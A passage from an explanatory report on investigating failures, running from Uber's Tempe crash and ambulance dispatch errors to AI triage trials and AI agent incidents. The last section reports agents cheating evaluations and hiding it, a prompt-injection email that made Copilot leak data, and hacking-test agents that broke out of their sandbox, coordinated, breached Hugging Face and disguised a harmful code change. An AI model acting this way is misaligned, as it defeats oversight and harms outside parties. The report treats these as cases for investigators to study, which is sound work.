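| Arizona | Allowed testing without a safety review | A person sat in the car and could take over | How Uber managed the risk |

Three of these decisions relied on the operator, although Uber had just made her job harder. She now had to take notes as well as watch the road, with no colleague beside her to notice if she picked up a phone. An analyst who looked at the software and the staffing separately could find each decision defensible and miss the problem they created together.

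An analyst still has to judge whether a decision that seemed right was reasonable. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers, so Uber's managers had a safer practice to compare with their own. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radar. It could probably have done this earlier, although the NTSB doesn't give the cost.

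CAST needs the most evidence of the four methods, including minutes, emails, budgets and interviews with people far from the scene. It usually takes weeks or months and requires an experienced analyst, so an ambulance service could not use it for every late arrival. It makes sense after a death, or when several organisations share control and no component has clearly failed.

AcciMap, a related method, covers the same levels of management and government with a simpler diagram. In the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Neville Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods by applying them to the Tempe crash. They recommended AcciMap for road collisions, along with an Actor Map, which lists everyone who could have helped create the conditions for a crash. Stanton and Salmon argue in *Actor Map and AcciMap* that these methods shift attention from the driver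 and the pedestrian to the wider influences on them. The recommendation rests on expert judgement, so it does not show that AcciMap leads to fewer crashes.

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used the Tempe investigation to develop a list of five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic category covers gaps in what people know about how a system behaves. This is useful for AI because a system may fail without anyone having made a mistake in the usual sense. Investigators can use the list as a reminder of where to look, but the control structure shows more clearly how one organisation's decision affected another's.

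None of these methods explains why the software kept changing Herzberg's label. The NTSB says the software never recognised her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. This explains the wrong predictions better than the wrong labels, since the software could identify pedestrians in general. An investigator could rerun the saved sensor data, changing one thing at a time, such as removing the bicycle, to see whether the label became stable.

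### Which cause comes first

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's poor oversight as contributing factors. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement.

Ranking the operator first among the causes is hard to justify by the counterfactual test, because an attentive operator and working factory braking would each probably have prevented the crash. In its own report, the NTSB describes people as very poor at monitoring automation and says that long distraction is a typical result. A safety plan that depends on this monitoring will eventually fail, whoever the operator is.

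In the board's defence, she had broken a clear rule, and its recommendations show that it understood the wider problem. All six were addressed to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state officials and one to Uber. But news reports tend to repeat the probable cause and leave out the rest. An investigator can avoid this by listing the contributing factors without ranking them, and ranking the remedies by how much harm each would prevent.

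### Using systems methods on frontier AI

Leveson's approach can also be used before an accident, in a form called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). An analyst draws the control structure and asks whether it would be dangerous for each command to be missing, given in the wrong situation, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long. For Uber's cars, the first question would have been what happens if neither the software nor the operator brakes.

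*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes using STPA on the most advanced AI systems, as other researchers had since 2022. Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. The best evidence of how much work STPA takes comes from two Google engineers, who spent five months part-time analysing one service. They found defects, and fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

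That is a small commitment for a large company, but Google's engineers may have known about those incidents during the analysis, which would have made the defects easier to spot. Mylius's demonstration concerns a hypothetical deployment, so it does not show that STPA prevents AI incidents. He presents STPA as an addition to testing the models. It suits organisations that already have monitoring, human reviewers and emergency procedures, because a dangerous gap can lie between two of these safeguards.

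### Do different analysts find the same causes?

If two competent teams can find different causes in the same evidence, a service may spend money on the wrong remedy. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight Swedish investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* and argued that each manual's assumptions about accidents steer investigators towards certain causes.

Analysts can also disagree when they use the same method. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a classification scheme based on Reason's model in an Australian military air traffic control unit. Several people coded the same incident reports, and some coded them again months later. Agreement was low both between people and between the same person's first and second codings, even for broad categories. In 2001, Wiegmann and Shappell, who developed the scheme, had reported good agreement on airline accidents,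 so training and the quality of the reports may matter a lot. Disagreement over labels is also less serious than disagreement over facts. One analyst could classify the operator's phone use as a "violation" and another as "poor supervision", and both could still recommend the same camera checks.

Hospitals have long used root cause analysis, a family of methods that often includes the five whys. In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) criticise the search for a single root cause, the poor quality of many investigations and the weak remedies that result. They also point out that teams usually study one incident in one hospital, so the teams miss patterns and can't fix problems that started elsewhere.

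Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from one American hospital over eight years. The most common type of remedy was training, at about 20 percent, followed by changes to processes and reminders of existing policy. The same kinds of incident kept happening. The analyses may still have prevented some incidents, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them. But training and reminders are a weak defence because they rely on people remembering what they were told, which a tired nurse or bored operator may fail to do.

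An organisation can cheaply test how reliable its causal analysis is by giving the same evidence to two teams working separately and comparing the causes and remedies they identify. It can then investigate further wherever the teams differ.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Investigators know the outcome, which makes it hard to judge people who didn't. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave students a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. All five groups then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

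Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent, while those who thought the British had won gave it about 57 percent. Students given a false outcome also rated that outcome as more likely. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, or to predict the answers of students who did not know it. Their estimates were still too high. This tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known is called hindsight bias.

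Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) reports five experiments on it. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 percent of patients died from the operation. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better if the man survived than if he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. The students who were asked about this said the outcome should not affect their ratings.

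Experts are also prone to this. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review real cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers made a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points.

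Investigators can still criticise decisions after an accident despite these biases. For example, evidence from before the Tempe crash supports Landsberg's claim that it was predictable. Uber's training used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they met such people routinely, so the company knew about the hazard. It is much less clear whether anyone could have predicted that the software would change its label for a woman with a bicycle so many times.

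An investigator can protect against both biases by writing down what each person knew at each moment, with the source, before judging any decision. The investigator can also give some reviewers the file with the outcome removed and ask what they would have done. Reviewers who already know the outcome can list reasons why things might have gone differently. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) found that hindsight bias shrank when neuropsychologists had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis.

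### Blameless review

In a blameless review, the team assumes that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and asks what made the mistake possible. The written account usually identifies people by role instead of name. Aviation and health care have versions of this practice, and software companies such as Etsy and Google popularized it among engineers.

The main argument for investigating without assigning blame is that witnesses who fear punishment say less. Uber encouraged its operators to report their own violations and their colleagues', but its disciplinary policy made using a phone while driving grounds for dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. No colleague ever reported the operator in the Tempe crash. Perhaps nobody had seen her use a phone while driving, since she usually worked alone, but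 a colleague who had would also have known that a report could get her fired.

Those 18 cases are a reason to look beyond one person. Uber could not say how often it checked the videos, so nobody can work out what share of operators used phones. But after several such cases, a manager should suspect that the job itself encourages phone use. Firing one operator would not fix that, because the replacement would be doing the same boring job.

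Critics object that blameless reviews let responsible people escape accountability. The operator in Tempe knew that using a phone was against the rules and watched a show anyway, which is different from misreading a confusing screen. Her managers also chose to leave her alone in the car and not to check the videos. If every account ends with "the system failed", Herzberg's family may reasonably feel that nobody has answered for her death. A company can also use the word "blameless" to protect its executives.

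Supporters reply that a review can be blameless without ending accountability. Under an approach called just culture, an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but can still punish recklessness or lying. James Reason suggested asking whether someone else with similar training might well have done the same thing in the same position. If so, punishing the individual will do little to prevent similar failures. Courts and regulators can hold their own inquiries without using what staff told the safety team.

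The reply is convincing for people who report their own mistakes, but less so for senior managers, who have more power to change the conditions and often control the review. In the Cruise case, executives decided to keep the cars on the road and chose what to tell regulators, so an account that named no roles would have hidden the most important decisions. A blameless review should therefore say which position made each decision and who will carry out each remedy. When senior managers' decisions are in question, someone outside their control should run the review.

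The people with the most control also aren't necessarily the ones who are blamed. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

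## Judging what harm the system caused

Investigators can establish why a system failed without knowing how much harm it did. Some patients die even when everything works, and many survive a long wait, so investigators have to work out how much later help arrived than it would have with a working system, and whether the delay changed the patient's outcome. They can usually tell from good records how late the help was, but they may not be able to say for certain whether the delay mattered to a single patient.

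### How late was the ambulance?

How late an ambulance was depends on what its arrival time is compared with. Suppose the dispatch software forecasts that a crew will arrive in 8 minutes, and the crew takes 14. That is 6 minutes later than forecast, 2 minutes later than usual for similar calls in that district, and 5 minutes later than another free ambulance could have arrived.

| Compared with | Delay | How the figure can mislead |
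|---|---|---|
| The software's forecast | 6 minutes | If the software picks a distant ambulance and predicts its journey correctly, this delay is zero |
| The usual time | 2 minutes | If the fault has existed for months, the usual time already includes it |
| The best vehicle actually available | 5 minutes | The records of where vehicles were may be wrong |

Comparing the vehicle sent with the best one available comes closest to showing what would have happened if the system had worked. The best available vehicle means the best one a working system could have chosen at the time, so an ambulance that unexpectedly became free two minutes later doesn't count. Investigators should also take positions from the vehicles' own equipment where they can, because the dispatch software's records may be wrong, as they often were in London in 1992.

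Adding up the delays of the worst-affected patients exaggerates the harm, because a fault that delays one patient can shorten another's wait. For example, if it sends two ambulances to each other's calls, one patient may wait longer and the other less. Each dispatch also affects which ambulances are free for later calls, so to judge a whole week, an investigator can rerun every call in order in a simulation with the fault corrected. The simulation depends on assumptions about travel times, so the investigator should first run it on an ordinary week and check that it reproduces the real arrival times.

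### What a few minutes do to survival

Researchers have studied the effect of delay most closely in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used the records of 1,667 patients in King County, Washington, to fit this equation:

survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × minutes to CPR − 1.1 × minutes to first shock − 2.1 × minutes to advanced care

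The minutes are counted from the patient's collapse. CPR means chest compressions, usually with rescue breaths, and a defibrillator delivers the shock. If nobody treats the patient, the chance of survival falls by 5.5 percentage points a minute.

Suppose a bystander starts CPR after 3 minutes, and the ambulance service gives a shock after 9 and advanced care after 11. The equation predicts 27 percent survival. If the ambulance comes 4 minutes later, predicted survival falls by 13 percentage points, to 14 percent. If nobody at the scene can do CPR, so CPR also starts 4 minutes later, it falls by 22 points, to 5 percent.

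These numbers are for patients with a relatively good chance of survival, who all had heart disease and a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Danish trial in which only about a fifth of the cardiac arrest patients had such a rhythm. The equation also can't hold for long delays, because it is a straight line that predicts survival below zero after about 12 minutes without treatment.

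Pell, Sirel and colleagues (2001) found much smaller effects when they analysed 10,554 cardiac arrests in Scotland. They estimated that reaching 90 percent of patients within 8 minutes would raise survival from 6 to 8 percent, and that a 5-minute target would raise it to 10 or 11 percent. Both studies were observational, so part of the difference in survival may be due to distance. People whom ambulances reach late may also live in remote places, where fewer neighbours can help.

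Most emergency calls are not cardiac arrests, and for many of them a delay of a few minutes has little effect on survival. An investigator should therefore estimate harm using figures from patients similar to those in the incident, and give a range. A count of deaths also leaves out other harm, such as hours of avoidable pain.

Even a good estimate of how many deaths a delay caused doesn't show which patients died because of it. If a delay lowers the chance of survival from 27 to 14 percent for 100 patients, 86 die instead of 73, so the delay causes 13 deaths. But the chance that it caused any particular one of the 86 deaths is only about 15 percent. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused each death would therefore attribute none of them to the delay.

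### The deaths blamed on London's failure

The claim that London's 1992 ambulance failure might have led to 20 deaths got a good deal of publicity, according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry report. The report quotes a document in which the union Nupe stated that an untested computer had "directly led to patients dying".

The claimed death toll was still being repeated after the inquiry. Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, wrote in *Safety failure* (1998) that the failure "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives". He cited the inquiry report for his account as a whole, but the report does not support that number.

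The inquiry team recommended that every outlet that had run such stories make clear that no coroner had confirmed them. The team had been told that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had blamed the service in none.

This is good evidence that nobody had proved the claim of 20 deaths, but poor evidence that nobody died because of delay. The 26 cases go back almost a year before the launch, and the team did not say how many concerned the two days in October. The report came out less than four months after the failure, so some inquests might not have finished. English coroners also look mainly at violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. If a patient died of a heart attack after waiting an hour for an ambulance, a doctor could certify a natural death, and no coroner would investigate the delay. The coroners also looked at one death at a time, which can miss deaths that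 only a comparison of many patients would reveal.

A rough calculation suggests that cardiac arrests alone could not account for 20 deaths. London received 1,500 emergency calls a day, according to Anderson. In Copenhagen, about one emergency call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest, and the same rate in London would mean about 20 arrests over the two days. At the Scottish survival rate, only one of those 20 patients would normally have lived. Nearly all of the 20 deaths would therefore have to come from other conditions, such as asthma, injuries, or heart attacks that led to cardiac arrest during the wait. That is possible with delays of several hours, but nobody has shown that it happened.

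The service could have looked into this in 1993 by tracing everyone for whom someone called an ambulance on those days, including those who gave up and went to hospital by car. It could then have compared the number who died within a month with the number for the same days of the week before and after. Even that might have missed a few extra deaths, because the number of deaths varies from day to day anyway.

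Similar disputes have followed other failures. In 2023, for example, San Francisco's fire department and Cruise disagreed about whether stopped robotaxis had delayed an ambulance whose patient died.

### Baltimore: an outage among other possible causes

On 24 June 2025, police in Baltimore restrained Dontae Melton during a mental health crisis and called for a medic. The dispatch software that links the city's police, fire and 911 departments was down, and no medic came. CBS News' *A mom says failures in Baltimore's 911 system led to her son's death* reports that almost an hour passed before an officer drove him to a hospital less than five minutes away, and that he later died.

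His mother, Eleshiea Goode, told city council members that the ambulance never came because the system was down. She also said that her son lay on scorching pavement, struggling to breathe, while the people standing over him laughed. Investigators from the Maryland Attorney General's office declined to charge any of the officers, but that decision does not establish which conditions contributed to his death.

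| Possible contributing factor | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The outage | Whether the request reached anyone who could send a medic, and how long other callers waited that day |
| The restraint | Body camera video showing how officers held him, and for how long |
| The heat | His temperature when he reached the hospital |
| An existing medical condition | Medical records and the medical examiner's findings |
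| The decision to keep waiting | Radio recordings showing when officers learned that no medic was coming |

The outage may explain why no medic came, but it doesn't explain the whole hour. Even with the same software failure, Melton would have reached the hospital three quarters of an hour sooner if an officer had driven him there after 10 minutes. The officers may have waited because they believed that a medic was a few minutes away, or that moving him was dangerous. If so, a rule for when to stop waiting would have been a useful fallback.

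Giving each factor a percentage of the blame would make little sense, because the factors affected one another. A longer wait meant more time in the heat and possibly more time under restraint. The heat may also have caused the outage, according to CBS News. On this evidence, an investigator could say with some confidence that the outage contributed to the delay. The investigator would need to know what the patient died of, and whether earlier treatment would have helped, before saying that the delay contributed to his death.

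### Seattle: what the AI advised and what is only alleged

The medical evidence can also be permanently missing. Pamela Hogan, the Seattle retiree whose 911 call went to a nurse line in 2022, was found dead in her apartment six weeks later. Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* gives the details that emerged in her estate's lawsuit.

Hogan, 71, called on 8 April 2022 with severe knee pain and could not get out of bed. A nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended that she get care within four hours. The ambulance took more than 10 hours. It was more than 6 hours late by the nurse's recommendation and more than 9 hours late by the one-hour limit that the city had applied until that year, but it was not late under the contract for the nurse line.

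She called 911 back four times and told a dispatcher that she had congestive heart failure. When the ambulance arrived, she did not answer her phone, and the crew left after three minutes, apparently without seeing her. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner's office gave the cause of death as probable heart disease.

Lawyers for the city and its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), pointed to calls made from her phone about two days later, which suggested that she had survived the wait. The estate's lawyers replied that her apartment contained receipts and food from before her 911 call but none from after it. Their medical experts thought that lying still for so long had probably worsened her heart problems, but the other side's experts disagreed.

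If she was alive two days later, the crew's departure may have mattered more than the 10-hour wait, because a crew that reached her could still have taken her to hospital. An investigator should treat the wait and the departure as separate failures and ask what would have happened without each. The court never had to decide, because AMR settled with the estate in 2026 on confidential terms.

A settlement is weak evidence about cause, because a defendant may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Fortune (2023) reported that Seattle would pay $1.86 million to the family of William Yurek, who died of a heart attack in 2021 after medics waited outside his home for the police. They waited because of a caution note attached to his address, which according to the lawsuit was about a previous tenant. The settlement doesn't show how long the note delayed the medics, or whether he would have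 lived without that delay.

Hogan's call came 20 months before the fire department says it began using live prompts from Corti's AI. The prompts only suggest sending a caller to the nurse line; they do not choose an ambulance or a route. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee in September 2026 that the software analyzes a caller's words, pace and tone, and that the dispatcher decides what to do (Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

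The department introduced the prompts without telling callers or holding a public review. It confirmed this in late May 2026, two months after the Seattle Times began asking. It had no figures to share on whether patients did better or worse. The medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but he said in 2025 that this had not happened. According to a report on the event where he spoke, he still considered the system validated and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls.

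The claim that the AI delayed care for particular patients remains an allegation, and Beekman's reporting identifies no patient who was harmed after a live prompt. Scoggins told the committee that tracking the waits for nurse-ordered ambulances was up to AMR, so the city was also poorly placed to find such a patient.

The University of Washington is evaluating the program. The hardest part will be working out what each dispatcher would have done without the prompt. If transfers rose by 32 percent because of the prompts, about 32 of every 132 transferred callers would otherwise have stayed with the fire department's dispatchers, but the records can't show which ones.

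The department could measure the effect on the whole group with a randomised test, hiding the prompts on half of its calls and comparing waiting times, hospital admissions and deaths between the two halves. Some experts want it to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1. The test would expose fewer callers to an unproven tool than showing the prompts on every call, and it would produce evidence about the tool. The experts could fairly object that callers in an emergency cannot refuse to take part.

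### Accurate alerts that changed little: the Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a test of this kind on Corti's cardiac arrest alerts from September 2018 to December 2019. Sayre was one of the researchers. The model listened to calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. A prominent alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen for calls in one group, while the system recorded the alert but hid it from the dispatcher for calls in the other.

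The trial included 5,242 calls that the model had flagged. Most turned out not to be cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues excluded these and some others, such as calls where somebody had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
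| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The difference in recognition was small enough to be due to chance. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85 percent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. Its alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. Dispatchers in the group that saw alerts missed 22 arrests, and they would have caught all of them if they had acted on every alert.

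The most likely reason dispatchers didn't act on the alerts is that most were wrong. About 18 percent of the calls the model flagged were cardiac arrests, compared with 56 percent of those that dispatchers suspected. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also didn't explain how it reached its predictions. A dispatcher who had seen several false alerts had some reason to keep trusting the caller's answers.

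Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests over the whole period but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7 percent, which may well be worth it, but on a busy night some other patient would have waited longer.

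The alerts may still have been useful. The researchers planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. The results are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of almost 7 points. The same dispatchers took part in both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls where the alert was hidden. Server problems kept the model from processing a quarter of all calls.

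### When staff follow the advice

Swedish dispatchers followed their software much more often. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a model for use when one ambulance became free and at least two patients with less urgent problems were waiting. In a random half of these situations, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The researchers then checked whether the ambulance had gone to the patient whose vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, turned out worst.

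Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3 percent of 660 situations with the model's advice and 62.5 percent of 585 without it. A random choice would have been right 55.7 percent of the time, partly because ties counted as correct.

The improvement is encouraging but fragile. The researchers stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations, and they warn that a different random estimate of missing vital signs could have made the result statistically insignificant. Some dispatchers may have repeated the randomisation until they got the advice, which would explain why the group with advice was larger. The trial excluded the most urgent patients and was not designed to show whether the advice saved lives.

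Dispatchers chose the patient the model recommended 80.9 percent of the time when they saw its advice and 54 percent of the time when the advice was hidden. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where a dispatcher appeared to follow the model, the decision would probably have been the same without it. Finding that a dispatcher agreed with bad advice therefore does not show that the advice caused the decision.

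The dispatchers also had trouble telling when to trust the model. The screen used red for high confidence and orange for low. The model was right 78.5 percent of the time at high confidence and 67.4 percent at low confidence, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases.

These two trials are nearly all the randomised evidence on AI in emergency dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, which covers research up to August 2026, found 18 studies, only two of them randomised trials. It rated one trial at high risk of bias and the other as raising some concerns, and found no consistent improvement across them.

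Research from other parts of medicine suggests that people can wrongly follow a system's advice or wrongly reject it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of the warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so a high override rate can reflect good judgement as well as carelessness.

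Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong advice affects radiologists' decisions. They gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent. The radiologists made every final decision themselves, as Seattle's dispatchers do.

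An ambulance service can measure how well dispatchers catch a model's mistakes before an incident by giving them recorded calls in a training room, some with deliberately wrong advice from the model. If they correct most of the wrong advice, their review is a real safeguard. Otherwise, the service should expect a fault in the model to reach patients, whoever formally makes the decision.

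## Investigating AI agents that acted outside their task

A dispatcher can reject a model's bad advice, but an AI agent carries out its own decisions and may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. If it does something nobody asked for, investigators have to explain a long series of actions, and the agent may behave differently when they give it the same task again.

### From "why" to "how often"

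Most AI agents rely on a language model, which calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and usually picks one partly at random. A different word early in a task can lead the agent to open a different file, which can change every later step.

Suppose a hospital's agent deletes a patient's record, and an investigator then repeats the task 50 times without a deletion. Those 50 runs don't rule out a recurring fault. If the agent deletes the record in 2 percent of runs, there is still a 36 percent chance that 50 runs in a row will go well (0.98 to the power of 50). As a rule of thumb, if a failure never occurs in a set of runs, its true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of runs. After 300 clean runs, the rate is probably below 1 percent, but an agent that handles 1,000 such tasks a day could still delete up to 10 records a day on average.

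Repeated runs are most useful for comparing conditions. As with other learned models, the investigator changes one thing at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, but has to count how often the deletion happens in each version. Instead of asking why the agent did this, the investigator asks how often it does it and under what conditions, which other people can check by repeating the runs. Each run needs a fresh copy of the database to keep the comparison fair and protect the real patients.

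### The agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act, and this text can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but training can cause a similar problem. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which heavy penalties for writing about cheating could lead a model to hide it.

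An investigator can treat an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If an agent wrote that it used an old price list because the new one was missing, the investigator can supply the new list and rerun the task several times. If the agent uses the old list just as often, the missing file was probably not the cause.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and list the records that help to identify each.

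| Group | What it covers | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (ordinary code that connects the model to its tools) | Change logs, system documentation, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | The wording of the task, the tools, and the information the agent received | User prompts, web pages and files, tool versions and error messages |
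| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Chains of thought, responses and actions |

"Cognitive" here describes mistakes an investigator can see in the agent's behaviour, and does not assume that the agent thinks as people do. System and contextual factors often lead to cognitive errors, so one incident can involve all three.

In an invented example, a clinic's agent answers patients' questions by looking up their appointments in a booking system. A patient asks when her scan is, and the agent tells her she has no appointment. The scan is the next morning, and she misses it.

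The booking system's log shows that it was overloaded and rejected the agent's request, which is a contextual factor. The scaffolding's log shows that it turned the rejection into an empty list of appointments, which is a system factor. The chain of thought contains "no appointments found", a correct reading of an empty list. An investigator who had only the conversation would have seen a confident false answer and probably blamed the model.

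Repeated runs can then measure how much each factor matters. Suppose the agent answers wrongly in 190 of 200 runs with the empty list, and in 14 of 200 when the scaffolding passes on the refusal message. Correcting the scaffolding would prevent most of the errors. But in those 14 runs the model received the message and still told the patient that she had no appointment, so the model also made a cognitive error. The clinic could add an instruction to report failed lookups. If it then got no wrong answers in 200 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

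Outsiders rarely have these records. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as malicious or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different remedies.

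### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents.

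About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the signals OpenAI had missed. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. OpenAI dealt with the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident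 response had grasped the significance of the messages.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. Each company had held part of the evidence, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

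### Two reports on the same events

OpenAI also invited in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
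|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Teams from across the company, outside lawyers, and the security firm CrowdStrike | Three researchers |
| Time | About five weeks | Six days on site, in three visits |
| Period covered | May to July | 26 June to 13 July |
| Evidence | Internal systems, training records, and reviews of millions of past runs | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
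| Main model | Shut down by 25 July | No access |
| Agents' main aim | Finding solutions to the test | Learning how the scoring worked |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period for the outside review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but it saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the misused software service on 6 July. According to METR, OpenAI said the replacement erased the agents' earlier messages, but OpenAI's own report says the company preserved the old service's storage. Both statements may be true, since the new service could have started empty while the old data survived. If so, another investigator could still use those messages to trace how the behaviour developed.

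### Transcripts as evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read, so METR had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out having been misled by it.

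METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but it found mistakes in their work. One left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Checking by hand helped, but METR could check only a small part. Investigators could also use a model from a second company, and hide known examples of misconduct in the data to measure how many each model misses.

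Missing transcripts were another problem. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. To test whether the set was complete, METR tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later found six, and a larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

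OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts found through a simpler, broader search, and METR traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the combined set. METR concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity. A sample of 100 can't quite establish that, because one untraced message is compatible with about 5 percent of all messages coming from agents outside the set. Still, the method takes little effort and would work for other incidents. An ambulance service could take a random sample of radio messages and check whether each one matches an entry in the dispatch log.

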